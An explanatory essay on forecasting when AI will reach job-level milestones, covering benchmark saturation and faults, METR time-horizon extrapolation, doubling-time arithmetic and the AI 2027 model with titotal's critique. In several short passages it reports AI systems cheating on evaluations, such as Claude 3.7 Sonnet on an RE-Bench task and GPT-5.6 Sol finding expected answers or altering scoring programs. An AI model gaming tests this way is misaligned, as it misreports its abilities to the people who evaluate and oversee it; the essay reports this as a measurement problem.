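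Milestones based on jobs are closer to what employers and governments want to know. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the forecast behind *AI 2027*, defines a **superhuman coder** by what it could do at one company. With 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers. On average, each agent would complete the coding tasks involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The agents must be able to handle tasks in any human researcher's area of expertise. Their job includes carrying out experiments but not deciding which ones to run.

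This is a very high standard. A company with 200 research engineers would have 6,000 agents, which together could do as much coding as 180,000 copies of its best engineer.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines an easier milestone, the **automated coder**, which "can fully automate an AGI project's coding work, replacing the project's entire coding staff". A footnote specifies that, in the present day, the automated coder working alone on 5% of the project's computing power would be as productive as the human coders working without any AI. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) places the milestone at the point when a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

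These similar descriptions can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a company's engineers and AI systems together produce 100 units of software a month, the AI systems alone would produce 60, and the engineers alone would produce 50. If it had to choose, the company would keep the AI systems, so it would have an automated coder by the 2026 wording. But laying off the engineers would reduce output by 40%, and few people would say that AI had replaced the entire coding staff. Since no company has to make this choice, outsiders would need an experiment or an honest answer from management to know what it would choose.

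A benchmark score is the easiest of the three to check, since the tasks and the scoring rule already exist. But it is only useful in a roadmap if people know what a high score means outside the test. One of Lifland and Jurkovic's forecasting methods addresses this problem. It starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, and estimates the remaining gap between a system that has mastered it and a superhuman coder.

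They counted a score of 1.5 as mastery, or "saturation", and thought it was roughly the level of the best human. The median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. They then listed what a system with 1.5 might still be unable to do:

- complete software projects that take people about a month
- work with more than 500,000 lines of code
- manage without ready-made tests, from only a vague description
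- handle several connected projects at once
- work on an AI company's own projects
- do all of this cheaply and quickly enough

They also added a gap for anything they had missed. Lifland's median estimates add up to about three and a half years of progress at the 2024 pace, and those of two professional forecasters to more than six. (Medians don't strictly add up like this, and the forecasters expected progress to speed up.) *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* argues that a system could do well on realistic tasks of about 500 lines of code and eight hours of skilled work, in a controlled environment, and still be very far from doing all of an AI company's coding.

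### When a benchmark stops working

A system can also score well without having even the narrow skill a test is meant to measure. Lifland and Jurkovic left out two of RE-Bench's seven tasks for this reason. In one, a system could succeed by luck if it had enough attempts. In the other, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated, and METR had not found a way to get it to attempt the task without cheating.

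SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, had faults that could make scores too low or too high. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, or 27.6% of the set. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of these problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, so a good system could lose marks for correct work. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training, which could let a weaker system gain marks from memory.

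By these percentages, at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems had faulty tests. To reach the milestone "95% on SWE-bench Verified", a system could fail only 25 problems, so it would have to pass at least 57 of the faulty ones. It might pass them because its solutions happened to suit the tests, or because it remembered the answers. Either way, the last few points would be poor evidence of better programming. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

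A benchmark can also stop measuring progress because systems solve nearly all of it. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard math problems from Epoch. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

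The two scores come from different versions. The original had 50 problems, and the corrected one, which Epoch published in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), has 43. The update addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems across all tiers. The corrections probably can't account for most of such a large rise, but they would have made a 2025 roadmap milestone of "90% on FrontierMath Tier 4" ambiguous unless the roadmap specified what would happen if the problems changed.

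Astra's score is strong evidence that it can solve very hard problems that other people set. It doesn't settle whether Astra meets a different milestone in Grace and colleagues' survey, which is to routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish, including coming up with the theorems. Tier 4 can also no longer show whether the next model is better, because scores have almost no room left to rise.

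Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. They favour tests with new questions every month, or with questions that developers never see. Such tests would make cheating and memorising harder, but a good enough system will still reach the top of any fixed scale. A roadmap writer who wants a benchmark milestone for 2030 should therefore name the version, the test conditions and who will choose a replacement if the benchmark becomes unusable or saturated. It may be simpler to make the job or task itself the milestone and treat benchmark scores as evidence of progress towards it.

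## Dating a milestone from a measured trend

A forecaster who uses a score as evidence of progress still has to turn it into a year. The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Choose a measure that bears on the milestone and has a record going back several years.
2. Fit a curve to the past values to find how fast the measure grows.
3. Decide which value would stand for the milestone.
4. Work out when the curve reaches that value.
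5. Repeat the calculation with other defensible inputs and give the range of dates.

If the measure doubles at a steady rate, the fourth step is one line:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current value)

The number of doublings left is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target to the current value. Going from 10 to 80 takes three doublings, so if each doubling takes six months, the wait is 18 months.

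### How METR measures a time horizon

The AI Futures Project has called METR's time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Witkin quotes this remark in *Against the METR graph* and disagrees with it. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Calculating it requires results from both people and AI systems on the same tasks.

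The current version has 228 self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for most tasks METR pays skilled professionals to finish as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the effect of a very slow attempt. Each AI system attempts every task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

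Next, METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the system's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* calls this a logistic regression, and it can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The same curve gives the 80% horizon. If b is 1, for example, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

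A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can succeed every time at some two-hour tasks and fail every time at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### When would the horizon reach a working month?

Suppose we count the milestone "AI systems run research projects unaided" as reached when an AI system can complete a month-long task. Someone who works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year works 2,000 hours, or about 167 a month. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person about 12 hours. Going from 12 hours to 167 takes 3.8 doublings.

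METR (2026) gave three doubling times when it released the current set of tasks in January 2026, each based on data going back to a different date. METR's estimate of the time horizon for Opus 4.6 is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The table shows when the horizon would reach 167 hours for each combination of doubling time and Opus 4.6 estimate.

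| Models included | Doubling time | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 66 hours | Starting from 5.3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 | October 2026 | October 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | July 2026 | November 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | June 2026 | April 2027 |

A roadmap that gives only "June 2027" leaves out that this date is the middle of a range more than two years wide. A fuller calculation would draw thousands of random pairs of starting values and doubling times and report the spread of the resulting dates. It should not treat the two inputs as independent, because if METR's figure for the newest model is too high by chance, the starting value will be too high and the fitted doubling time too short, and both errors make the date too early.

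The 12-hour starting value and the doubling times also come from slightly different analyses. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, and only the starting value includes the correction. According to METR's note, the correction lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, which is about a third of one doubling, out of roughly eight since the start of 2024. Applying it to the 89-day doubling time would lengthen that to roughly 92 days and move the projected date of January 2027 about two weeks later, a trivial change compared with the other uncertainties.

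### Asking for 80% success

Few employers would give a month's work to a system that fails half the time. At 80% success, METR's measured time horizon in May 2026 was 3.1 hours, which is 5.8 doublings short of a work month of 167 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach 167 hours in about 23 months, in April 2028. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) suggests the trend may have sped up to that pace in 2024. Doubling every 89 days would move the date to October 2027, and doubling every 196 days would move it to June 2029.

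This assumes that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% one. METR says that the two trends have been very similar and expects the same at higher levels of reliability, but it has not measured a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that nobody knows whether the curves for 95% or 99% will keep rising. He is right that the data is missing, so this trend cannot yet be used to date a milestone that requires near-perfect work.

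Some evidence suggests that reliability is improving too, though on much shorter tasks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. If that limit more than tripled in a year, its doubling time was at most seven and a half months.

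### Which years to fit

The choice between METR's three doubling times moves the central date by 13 months. A trend fitted only to recent models is better if something about AI development really changed in 2023 or 2024, but it uses fewer models, so one unusual result can change the slope. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the 131-day estimate and none for the 89-day estimate.

The measured doubling time depends on the tasks used as well as the years covered. With the previous set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. METR then added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, and the figure fell to 131 days, so part of the apparent speed-up came from changing the test. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 went down by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's went up by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are an improvement but probably have a slightly different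 mix of difficulty.

Cotra's forecast shows how much the choice of doubling time can matter. In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, she predicted the best horizon at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours. She suspected that progress had sped up, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours weeks later, and by March she considered the forecast much too conservative. A 131-day doubling time would have given a central estimate of just over 40 hours, and an 89-day doubling time would have given well over 100.

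Doublings may not all be equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks hardly became harder for AI as human time rose from about two minutes to 30. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

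GPT-4's horizon was about three and a half minutes in 2023, so the windows that start in 2023 and 2024 both include some of this easy stretch. METR's figures also rise quickly after it, from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later. That is a doubling about every 113 days, and all of the growth was above 30 minutes. Two models are thin evidence, but they suggest that the fast pace was not only an effect of easy tasks, which weakens the case for preferring a slower doubling time.

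All these calculations assume a constant doubling time. If doublings get shorter as AI speeds up AI research, a one-month horizon will arrive earlier than calculated.

### Few tasks near the top

METR expects only 31 of its tasks to take a person eight hours or more. People have been timed completing five of those, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of where the model's ability ends. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

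METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The 167-hour threshold is about ten times that, so even if a system reached it on schedule, this test could not confirm it.

Errors in the human times affect the horizon more than they affect its growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts, small numbers of testers and guessed times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but an error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. This is 1.2 doublings, or between three and a half and eight months in the table. The source is a blog post for which AI wrote nearly all the code, but the finding makes sense, because an error that changes every task time by the same factor moves the trend line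 up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, the doubling time could also be wrong if METR's best testers took the hardest tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

METR released a harder test in November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially. The longer tasks should raise the 16-hour ceiling, but the results will depend even more on estimated human times, because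 paying several experts to spend weeks on the same task is expensive.

### What to do with cheating

Cheating can distort a time horizon as well as a benchmark score, for instance when a model finds the expected answers or changes the scoring program. METR reported in June 2026 that the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

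A milestone based on time horizons needs a rule for scoring runs in which the system cheats. Counting every such run as a failure is harsh if the system could have done the task honestly, but counting it as a success gives credit for work the system didn't do. The two methods give 11 and 270 hours, a difference of 4.6 doublings, which is more than the 3.8 in the original calculation. By the higher figure, AI had already passed a working month by June, while the lower one puts GPT-5.6 Sol no closer to it than Opus 4.6 had been in February.

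### From test tasks to real work

Suppose all of these problems went away, and a system reliably completed METR's month-long tasks in January 2027. We still could not tell from the trend whether the system could run research projects, because the trend only measures performance on METR's kind of task.

METR gives three reasons why a long time horizon does not mean that AI can do a job. First, the people it times know little about a task before they start, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours. Someone who already knows the project may be much faster. Second, time horizons differ greatly between fields. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but from different starting levels, and it expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Third, most jobs involve other people and results that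 a computer cannot score. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and their scores dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

Witkin points to other differences that METR acknowledges. None of the tasks requires working with or competing against others, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. He concludes that we can learn "almost nothing" from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. That seems too strong, because scores on artificial tasks can still show that systems are improving, even if they do not show how much work the systems could take over.

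Forecasters can account for the gap by raising the threshold. If running a real project is ten times as demanding as a clean task of the same length, the system needs another 3.3 doublings, which would take about 10 months if each doubling takes 89 days, or 21 months if each takes 196. The factor of ten is invented, but stating it lets readers object to it. A roadmap that goes straight from "one-month horizon" to "runs research projects" implies a factor of one.

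A better way is to measure success at work. In a November 2026 update, OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed real research tasks on their own:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A curve like METR's, drawn through each month's two figures, crosses 50% at about 50 minutes in March and just over two hours in October, so the horizon doubled about every five months. At that pace, it would reach 167 hours around May 2029, more than a year after the latest central date from METR's trend. Two curves with two points each are far too few for a serious forecast, and OpenAI's researchers may have given agents different kinds of work as the agents got better. But the calculation shows that choosing between test tasks and real ones can affect the date as much as choosing a doubling time.

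The success rate also depends on the type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. An average would hide low success rates on tasks that might hold up a whole project.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the gap is much larger at 80% success, and growing. He compares OpenAI's and Google's internal data with time horizons that forecasters estimated from a broader index of AI ability. For the same models, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the leading model on 1 September 2026, he gives an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours. He puts this at 133 times OpenAI's figure, which would make OpenAI's about 12 minutes.

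The ratio of 133 probably reflects the estimate as much as the test. METR's 80% figure was 3.1 hours in May, and one doubling in four months would make it about six hours in September rather than 26.7. Six hours is still around 30 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so Naam has found a real gap even if the larger ratio overstates it. Some of the gap may come from real tasks that were impossible as set, an objection he discusses.

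Progress may also be slower in the parts of research that are hardest to test. Newsroom America reports that, in its November update, METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a system on millions of coding problems that a computer checks, but this kind of training is harder for choosing a research direction because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

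METR has tried another measure that allows for open-ended work, the "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. It is the budget at which an AI system and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI system achieves more for the same money. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. This test is closer to the research milestone than a set of programming problems is, because the system has to come up with ideas and its failed attempts count against the budget. But it covers only one contest, the estimate of what people spend is very uncertain, and there is no long record to extrapolate from.

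### Computing power, spending and the Epoch index

Some forecasters start from the computing power and investment that go into AI systems. These are easier to project than abilities, at least for a few years, because companies announce data centres and order chips well before they use them. Sarma and colleagues consider these trends informative because computing power follows from the economics of hardware and investors are risking their own money. They also cite scaling laws, the regular relationships between the computing power used to train a model and how well it performs.

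A forecaster can use such trends to estimate how much computing power a company will be able to use in 2028, provided that energy and money do not run short. To predict when AI will be able to run research projects, the forecaster must also assume how much computing power that takes, because no one has built such a system. The relationship between computing power and ability also changes. Bengio and colleagues write that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. A forecast that counted only the initial training would miss these gains. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically, even with hundreds of billions of dollars in planned data centres.

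Composite scores are a compromise between inputs and individual tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, so a single faulty or saturated test matters less. The leading score has risen fairly steadily. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article, reports estimates of 14 points a year since late 2024 from Epoch and 16.4 points a year since August 2025 from OpenAI, which uses an internal version of the index. Because the score rises by a roughly constant number of points each year rather than by doubling, the time to reach a milestone is the number of points remaining divided by the yearly gain. A 20-point gap would take about 17 months to close at Epoch's rate and about 15 at OpenAI's.

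The index has grown steadily, so its trend is good for predicting its own future values. It can also be a useful check on a dramatic result from another measure. When METR's chart showed Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours in May 2026, Marcus noted that the model was not far off the trend on Epoch's broader index.

But a point on the index has no everyday meaning. People can at least argue about a threshold of a working month, but nobody knows whether AI would need another 20 points or another 60 to run research projects. At 14 points a year, that difference is almost three years. Forecasters can convert points into hours, as in the estimates that Naam criticises, but the date then includes errors from the conversion and from both measures.

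The index also depends on which models it includes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unreleased models. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. With public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump with no lasting change of pace. If the faster rate is right and continues, 20 points would take about nine months instead of 17. Outsiders cannot properly check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

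## How the choice of curve can decide the year

Forecasters often assume that a trend will keep doubling at a steady pace. Changing that assumption can move a forecast date by years, even with the same data and milestone. One example is the model that Lifland and Jurkovic published in April 2025 to support *AI 2027*. It forecasts when an AI company will have a superhuman coder, which could take over all of the company's coding.

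### What went into the model

Lifland and Jurkovic started from the 80% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR had measured at 15 minutes. METR's data gave a doubling time of 7 months over 2019 to 2025 but 3.5 months since 2024, and results on SWE-bench Verified gave 2.5 months. They settled on 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9.

Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed about how long the horizon had to become. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of working time (about 250 hours, at 2,000 working hours a year), and Lifland chose 10 years (about 20,000 hours). Lifland thought six months would be enough if the horizon were measured on a company's real projects and timed against its best people. He raised this to 10 years mainly to allow for the differences between METR's test and real work. He was very uncertain about the figure, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years.

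Lifland and Jurkovic also had to choose a curve. In the exponential case, every doubling takes 4.5 months. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Lifland gave each case a 45% chance, while Jurkovic gave the exponential case 50% and the superexponential case 40%. Both left 10% for a curve that slows down.

Finally, they added about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, subtracted about one because companies have better models than they have released, and allowed for AI speeding up AI research. They ran the calculation many times, drawing most inputs from ranges. Lifland's median was August 2027, though his most likely year was 2026. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he says the team tried to give the most likely timeline, and that one could debate whether this means the median or the mode.

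### Why the horizon becomes infinite

The superexponential case has an odd property, which follows from a little algebra. Call the first doubling time T₀ and the fraction by which each doubling shortens a. The first doubling takes T₀, the second T₀(1 − a), the third T₀(1 − a)², and so on. Let S be the total time for n doublings. Multiplying S by (1 − a) gives the same list of terms moved along by one place, so nearly everything cancels when we subtract it:

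S − (1 − a)S = T₀ − T₀(1 − a)ⁿ

The left side is just aS, so

S = T₀ × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) ÷ a

As n grows, (1 − a)ⁿ shrinks towards zero and S approaches T₀ ÷ a. With T₀ at 4.5 months and a at 10%, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. If the count starts in March 2025, the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. The starting horizon does not appear in T₀ ÷ a, so the date is the same whether that horizon is 15 minutes or 15 seconds.

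The table gives the waiting time in months from a 15-minute horizon, before any allowance for AI speeding up research.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Infinite horizon | Jurkovic's 250 hours | Lifland's 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | never | 45 | 73 |
| 2% | 225 | 41 | 63 |
| 5% | 90 | 36 | 51 |
| 10% | 45 | 29 | 37 |

Lifland's threshold is 16.3 doublings away. At a steady pace, the horizon reaches it in 73 months, in April 2031. With the 10% rule, where the 10% figure was a guess, it takes 37 months, so the date is April 2028. The two dates are three years apart even though they use the same measurements and milestone.

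The 10% rule also hides uncertainty about how long a task the AI system must manage, which is arguably the hardest question in the forecast. Lifland's interval for this threshold runs from one month to 1,200 years, a factor of more than 14,000. Moving from the bottom of that range to the top delays the superhuman coder by more than five years in the exponential case, but by only 13 months in the superexponential case, because the later doublings go by so quickly.

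### AI that speeds up AI research

Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that half of AI progress in 2024 came from better methods and half from more computing power. In their model, AI systems gradually sped up the work on methods until superhuman coders existed. Lifland's median estimate was that this work would then go 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic's figure was 5.5.

It applied this speed-up to every curve, so the doubling time shrank even in the case labelled "exponential". The AI Futures Project later reported the dates that the April model gives with Lifland's median inputs. The first row below is a rough calculation of the dates from the same inputs without the research speed-up. It includes the adjustments for cost and unreleased models.

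| | Superexponential | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Without research speed-up | July 2028 | July 2031 |
| With research speed-up | January 2027 | September 2028 |

The research speed-up brings the date forward by 18 months in one case and 34 in the other, so it matters about as much as the curve. Without it, neither curve reaches a superhuman coder in 2027 with these inputs.

### The method with gaps

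Lifland put more weight on the model's second method, "benchmarks and gaps". This method adds up the time AI systems need to master RE-Bench and then to close each remaining gap between mastering it and matching a superhuman coder. To close the first gap, they must be able to handle month-long projects.

The choice of curve matters much less here because the horizon needs fewer doublings. At Lifland's median inputs, it rises from about 2.7 hours to about 90, which is five doublings. If the first doubling takes three months, all five take 15 months at a steady pace and about 12 with the 10% rule.

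But other guesses replace the curve. Lifland's median was 2028 and Jurkovic's was 2027. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, endorsed the method but got January 2032, according to *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*. One reason was that FutureSearch estimated AI systems would need 18 months to learn to work without ready-made tests, while Lifland estimated six months and Jurkovic three. The FutureSearch forecasters noted that AI agents working on RE-Bench had checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts, so the agents might struggle without a score to check. But the forecasters thought systems able to pass the earlier milestones would probably have overcome this particular weakness.

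*Comments on AI 2027* records a more general objection to the method. People are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they keep finding new gaps after AI systems have crossed the old ones. Its reply is that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from superhuman coding, though it accepts that chess once fooled people in this way. Both forecasts add time for unforeseen gaps, five and a half months in Lifland's and nearly 15 in FutureSearch's, but it is hard to see how anyone could show that either figure is right.

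### Titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model after reading its code and write-up. Many of the objections concern the superexponential curve. The model drew the doubling time and the threshold from wide ranges, but it fixed the 10% in every superexponential run, even though this was one of its most influential numbers. It also fixed the starting horizon at exactly 15 minutes, despite METR's wide error bars.

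Titotal also thought the arguments for the curve were weak. Lifland and Jurkovic had noted that horizons had grown faster since 2024, but this was based on few data points and could equally mean a switch to a faster steady pace. They had also argued that, for people, going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks is a smaller step than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. That may be true, but the 10% rule implies that the first step takes about 63% as long as the second, and nothing in the write-up supports that figure. Titotal doubted that the argument would carry over to AI systems, since they learn from examples and there are far more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. Another argument was that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, but this counts against the curve, because if older models waited longer for release, true progress was slower than the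 release dates suggest.

A Reddit user tried starting the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still in mid-2026, and the median was 2035. The most likely date stayed that early because, in the formula's superexponential case, the lower start adds less than eight months. It adds almost 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a steady pace.

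Titotal then drew six curves through METR's measurements, each with a plausible story behind it, and endorsed none of them.

| Assumption | Reaches 250 hours | Reaches 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| The April model's superexponential case, with Jurkovic's inputs and research speed-up | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Steady doubling at the 2024–2025 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
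| Gentle acceleration fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Steady doubling at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

The 11 measurements were too few to rule out most of these curves. Titotal also fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, and they matched the past data about equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. A good fit to so little data is therefore almost no help in choosing which curve to extend.

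The critique also objected to a graph on the *AI 2027* website that showed one smooth curve rising to a superhuman coder in 2027. According to the caption, each doubling was 15% easier, but the model used 10%. Lifland confirmed that the model had not produced the curve, which he said was meant to give a rough sense of the model. Kokotajlo and the writer of Astral Codex Ten had since plotted new AI results on versions of the graph and treated a good match as weak evidence for the forecast, when it was evidence only for a hand-drawn curve.

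For the second method, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores to estimate when AI systems would master the benchmark. Titotal found that the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves instead of the fitted ones. Jurkovic's dates were mostly earlier than the fit gave. The fit also depended on a guess that scores would level off at around 2.0. Mastery means a score of 1.5, so a curve with a ceiling of 1.4 would never reach it.

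### What the forecasters conceded

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied briefly at the time and more fully in December 2025, in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes. They agreed that the graph was not representative, withdrew the argument about release dates and accepted that they had combined the parts of the second method badly.

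The most serious mistake was a bug in the research speed-up. In Lifland and Jurkovic's example, work on AI methods should go 1.87 times as fast as in 2024 by the time AI is halfway to a superhuman coder, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. Fixing this alone moves Lifland's median by about nine months. Lifland had already made an update in May 2025, after comments from Johnson, that moved the first method's median by 18 months, mostly by accounting for research getting harder as the easier discoveries run out. The update also replaced the fixed 10% with a range.

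Together, the corrections moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo say revisions like this are normal in a young field, and that 30% is still a lot. Both points are fair, but anyone who relied on the original median was using a date that moved by more than two years once other people checked the work.

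Titotal had shown that a curve fitted to the RE-Bench scores without a ceiling set in advance levels off almost immediately, at around 0.5. The forecasters replied that known solutions already score 1.0, so nobody should take such a ceiling seriously. They are right, and it can be reasonable to overrule a statistical fit for reasons like this. But their write-up should not have left readers thinking that the fit had produced the dates.

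### The argument over superexponential growth

Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded nothing about the curve itself. They now think they should have given superexponential growth more than a 45% chance, and they offer two arguments they had developed poorly the first time.

One argument for faster-than-exponential growth comes from METR's own paper. If an AI system can do everything that expert humans can, at the required success rate, then no task is too long for it and its horizon is infinite. A steadily doubling horizon never becomes infinite, so if such a system ever arrives, growth must at some point be faster than exponential. Titotal found an infinite horizon unreasonable, since a person with unlimited time could accomplish almost anything. The forecasters answer that the horizon compares AI with people, so an AI system that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite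 horizon.

This is a good argument that the curve bends eventually, but it doesn't show when. Growth could stay exponential until shortly before such a system appears.

They also argue that long projects, whatever their subject, repeatedly require planning, splitting up the work, and noticing and correcting mistakes. An AI system that improves at these skills should therefore improve at many long tasks at once. Short tasks, they argue, depend more on separate pieces of knowledge, which the system has to learn one by one.

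Titotal objected that the curve leads to absurd results. With the April model's inputs, the horizon grows from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks. Computing power and training data would hardly change in that time, and the model counts AI's help with research separately, so it is hard to say what would cause the improvement. Lifland's own intuition does not match the curve either. When he compared the difficulty of various steps without looking at what his answers implied, the answers suggested that each doubling should be about 7% easier than the one before between hours and weeks, but 30% easier between weeks and years. He kept a single rate because he found no better formula that was as simple, and he says he is very open to changing it.

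The forecasters have a better answer to the 15-nanosecond test. They think the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is. If the horizon were 15 nanoseconds, the next doubling would take about 16 years by the 10% rule, instead of 4.5 months, and the infinite horizon would be more than 160 years away. On this view, the Reddit user should have changed the doubling time along with the horizon. This answer avoids the absurd result, but it also means that the date depends heavily on the current doubling time and on the 10% figure, which nobody had measured.

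### Is a flawed model better than none?

Titotal objected to people basing life decisions on a rough model, but not to rough models as an intellectual exercise. Titotal wants a model used for such decisions to have either strong theoretical reasons behind it or a record of matching data, and thinks this one had neither. Titotal recommends that people instead make plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

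Lifland and Kokotajlo say they would like more data too, but argue that a model limited to measured factors would leave out some that everyone expects to matter, such as AI's help with research. They say the alternative to modeling is intuition, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". They call their model the "least bad" one available and challenge others to build a better one.

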